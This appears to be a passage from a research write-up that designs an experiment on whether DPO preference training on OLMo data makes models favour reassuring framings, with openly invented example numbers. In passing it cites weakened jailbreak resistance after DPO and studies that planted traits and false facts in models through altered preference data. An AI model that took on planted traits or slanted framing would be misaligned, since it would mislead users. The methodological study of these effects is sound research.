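In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched OLMo 3's preference data for concepts that separate chosen from rejected answers, without choosing a particular behaviour in advance. Their analysis pointed to weaker resistance to jailbreaks after DPO. According to Ai2, they also found that training would make the model more willing to write stories in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond. A researcher would be unlikely to think of testing for that, and might also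 overlook a preference for favourable framing such as "90% survive".

### A two-by-two framing experiment

A small experiment on framing can combine these methods. Every run starts from the same released SFT checkpoint and uses the same prompts. Half the runs do SFT on the chosen answers, and the other half do DPO on the pairs. Within each half, some runs use the released answers and the rest use rewritten ones in which both answers in a pair share a frame.

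Both answers in each pair should use the same frame, picked by a coin toss. If the chosen answer says "90% survive" and the rejected one says "10% die", both would be changed to use one of those two phrases. Copying the chosen answer's wording into the rejected one would leave the chosen answers unchanged, so the two sets of SFT runs would be identical.

Suppose the starting checkpoint has a favourable-frame rate of 54%, and the four combinations give these averages over several seeds:

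| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Released data | Rewritten data | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 58% | 53% | 5 points |
| DPO | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
| Difference between methods | 13 points | 2 points | 11 points |

In this invented result, DPO on the original data raises the rate by 17 points, from 54% to 71%. When the data are rewritten so that the answers in each pair share a frame, DPO raises it by only 1 point. Nearly all the drift therefore depends on the framing in the data, which would be strong evidence against the idea that DPO favours good news whatever the data contain.

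The *interaction* is the difference between the two data effects:

$$(71-55)-(58-53) = 11 \text{ points}$$

DPO responded more strongly than SFT to the framing in the released data. This holds in log-odds as well as in percentage points. In log-odds, the data effects are 0.69 for DPO and 0.20 for SFT.

If both data effects were 16 points, the interaction would be zero, and the released answers would have shifted framing equally under either objective. If DPO instead gave 71% on both versions, the cause would be something other than the explicit frames, such as the style or length of the chosen answers.

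#### Seeds and settings

The interaction combines four averages, so it needs more runs than a single comparison. If individual runs with the same data and method have a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and each combination has $m$ runs, the standard error from training is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 2 points, the rough figure from the refusal experiments, three seeds give a 95% interval of about ±5.3 points and five seeds give ±3.8. Either number of seeds would clearly show an interaction of 11 points, but one of 4 points would need more runs.

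OLMo 2 1B is a sensible model to start with. Based on the compute reported by Wangsajaya and colleagues, one DPO run takes about 24 GPU-hours. Five seeds for each combination of objective and data would make 20 runs, or at most about 480 GPU-hours, since SFT on the chosen answers takes less compute than DPO. Using the same data order for the released and rewritten versions should remove some of the noise.

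The effects of 5 and 16 points each come from comparing runs with identical settings, but the interaction compares runs with different settings, because SFT and DPO need different learning rates and only DPO has a $\beta$. A longer DPO run might produce a data effect of 25 points without any change to the objective. Researchers should therefore test at least two learning rates for each method and compare runs with equal Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting checkpoint.

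### What rewriting may disturb

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) repeated OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage with altered data. They rewrote existing answers to make the model favour Italian food, and used new preference pairs to teach it false facts about baking cakes and a habit of mentioning submarines. The data generation and training methods affected how easily researchers could detect a trait in the model's activations, even among versions that showed the trait about equally often. The rewriting method is therefore likely to affect the probe results in a framing study that uses probes as well as answers.

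A language model that rewrites "90% survive" as "10% die" may also alter nearby sentences or add phrasing typical of its own writing. It may also make one answer longer, which could undo Ai2's correction for length. The best control is a third version of the data in which the same model edits the same passages but keeps their frames. If DPO on this version still gave about 71%, the editing alone could not explain the fall to 55%.

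The labels are harder to handle, since GPT-4o may have preferred an answer partly because it said "90% survive", and rewriting removes that reason. Judging the pairs again would make the labels fit the new text, but it would also change which answers the model learns from. It is better to keep the original labels in the main experiment and have a judge rescore a sample to see how many would change.

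Some favourable framing may also survive the rewriting. An answer that says "10% die" can still be reassuring in every other sentence. The opinion experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a teacher's preferences can also pass through answers on unrelated subjects. If DPO on the rewritten data still raised the favourable-frame rate, either of these could be the cause, so the result would not show that DPO itself produces favourable framing.

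Other methods leave the answers untouched. Bhalla and colleagues tested one that changes the reward to

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda_s\,s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted trait and $\lambda_s$ sets the size of the correction. Another adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, both methods substantially reduced traits that the researchers had planted, including cheerfulness and overconfidence. Both could be used with the released preference pairs, and agreement with the rewritten version would make an artefact of the editing less likely.

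There may also be too few explicit frames in the data for rewriting them to have a measurable effect, so a positive control would help to interpret a null result. Bhalla and colleagues planted their traits by rewriting the SFT answers for 5% of prompts and creating new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. A framing study could add the same share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer always uses the favourable wording and the rejected answer never does. If the favourable-frame rate still did not rise, the test or the training would be too weak to show the smaller effect of the released data.
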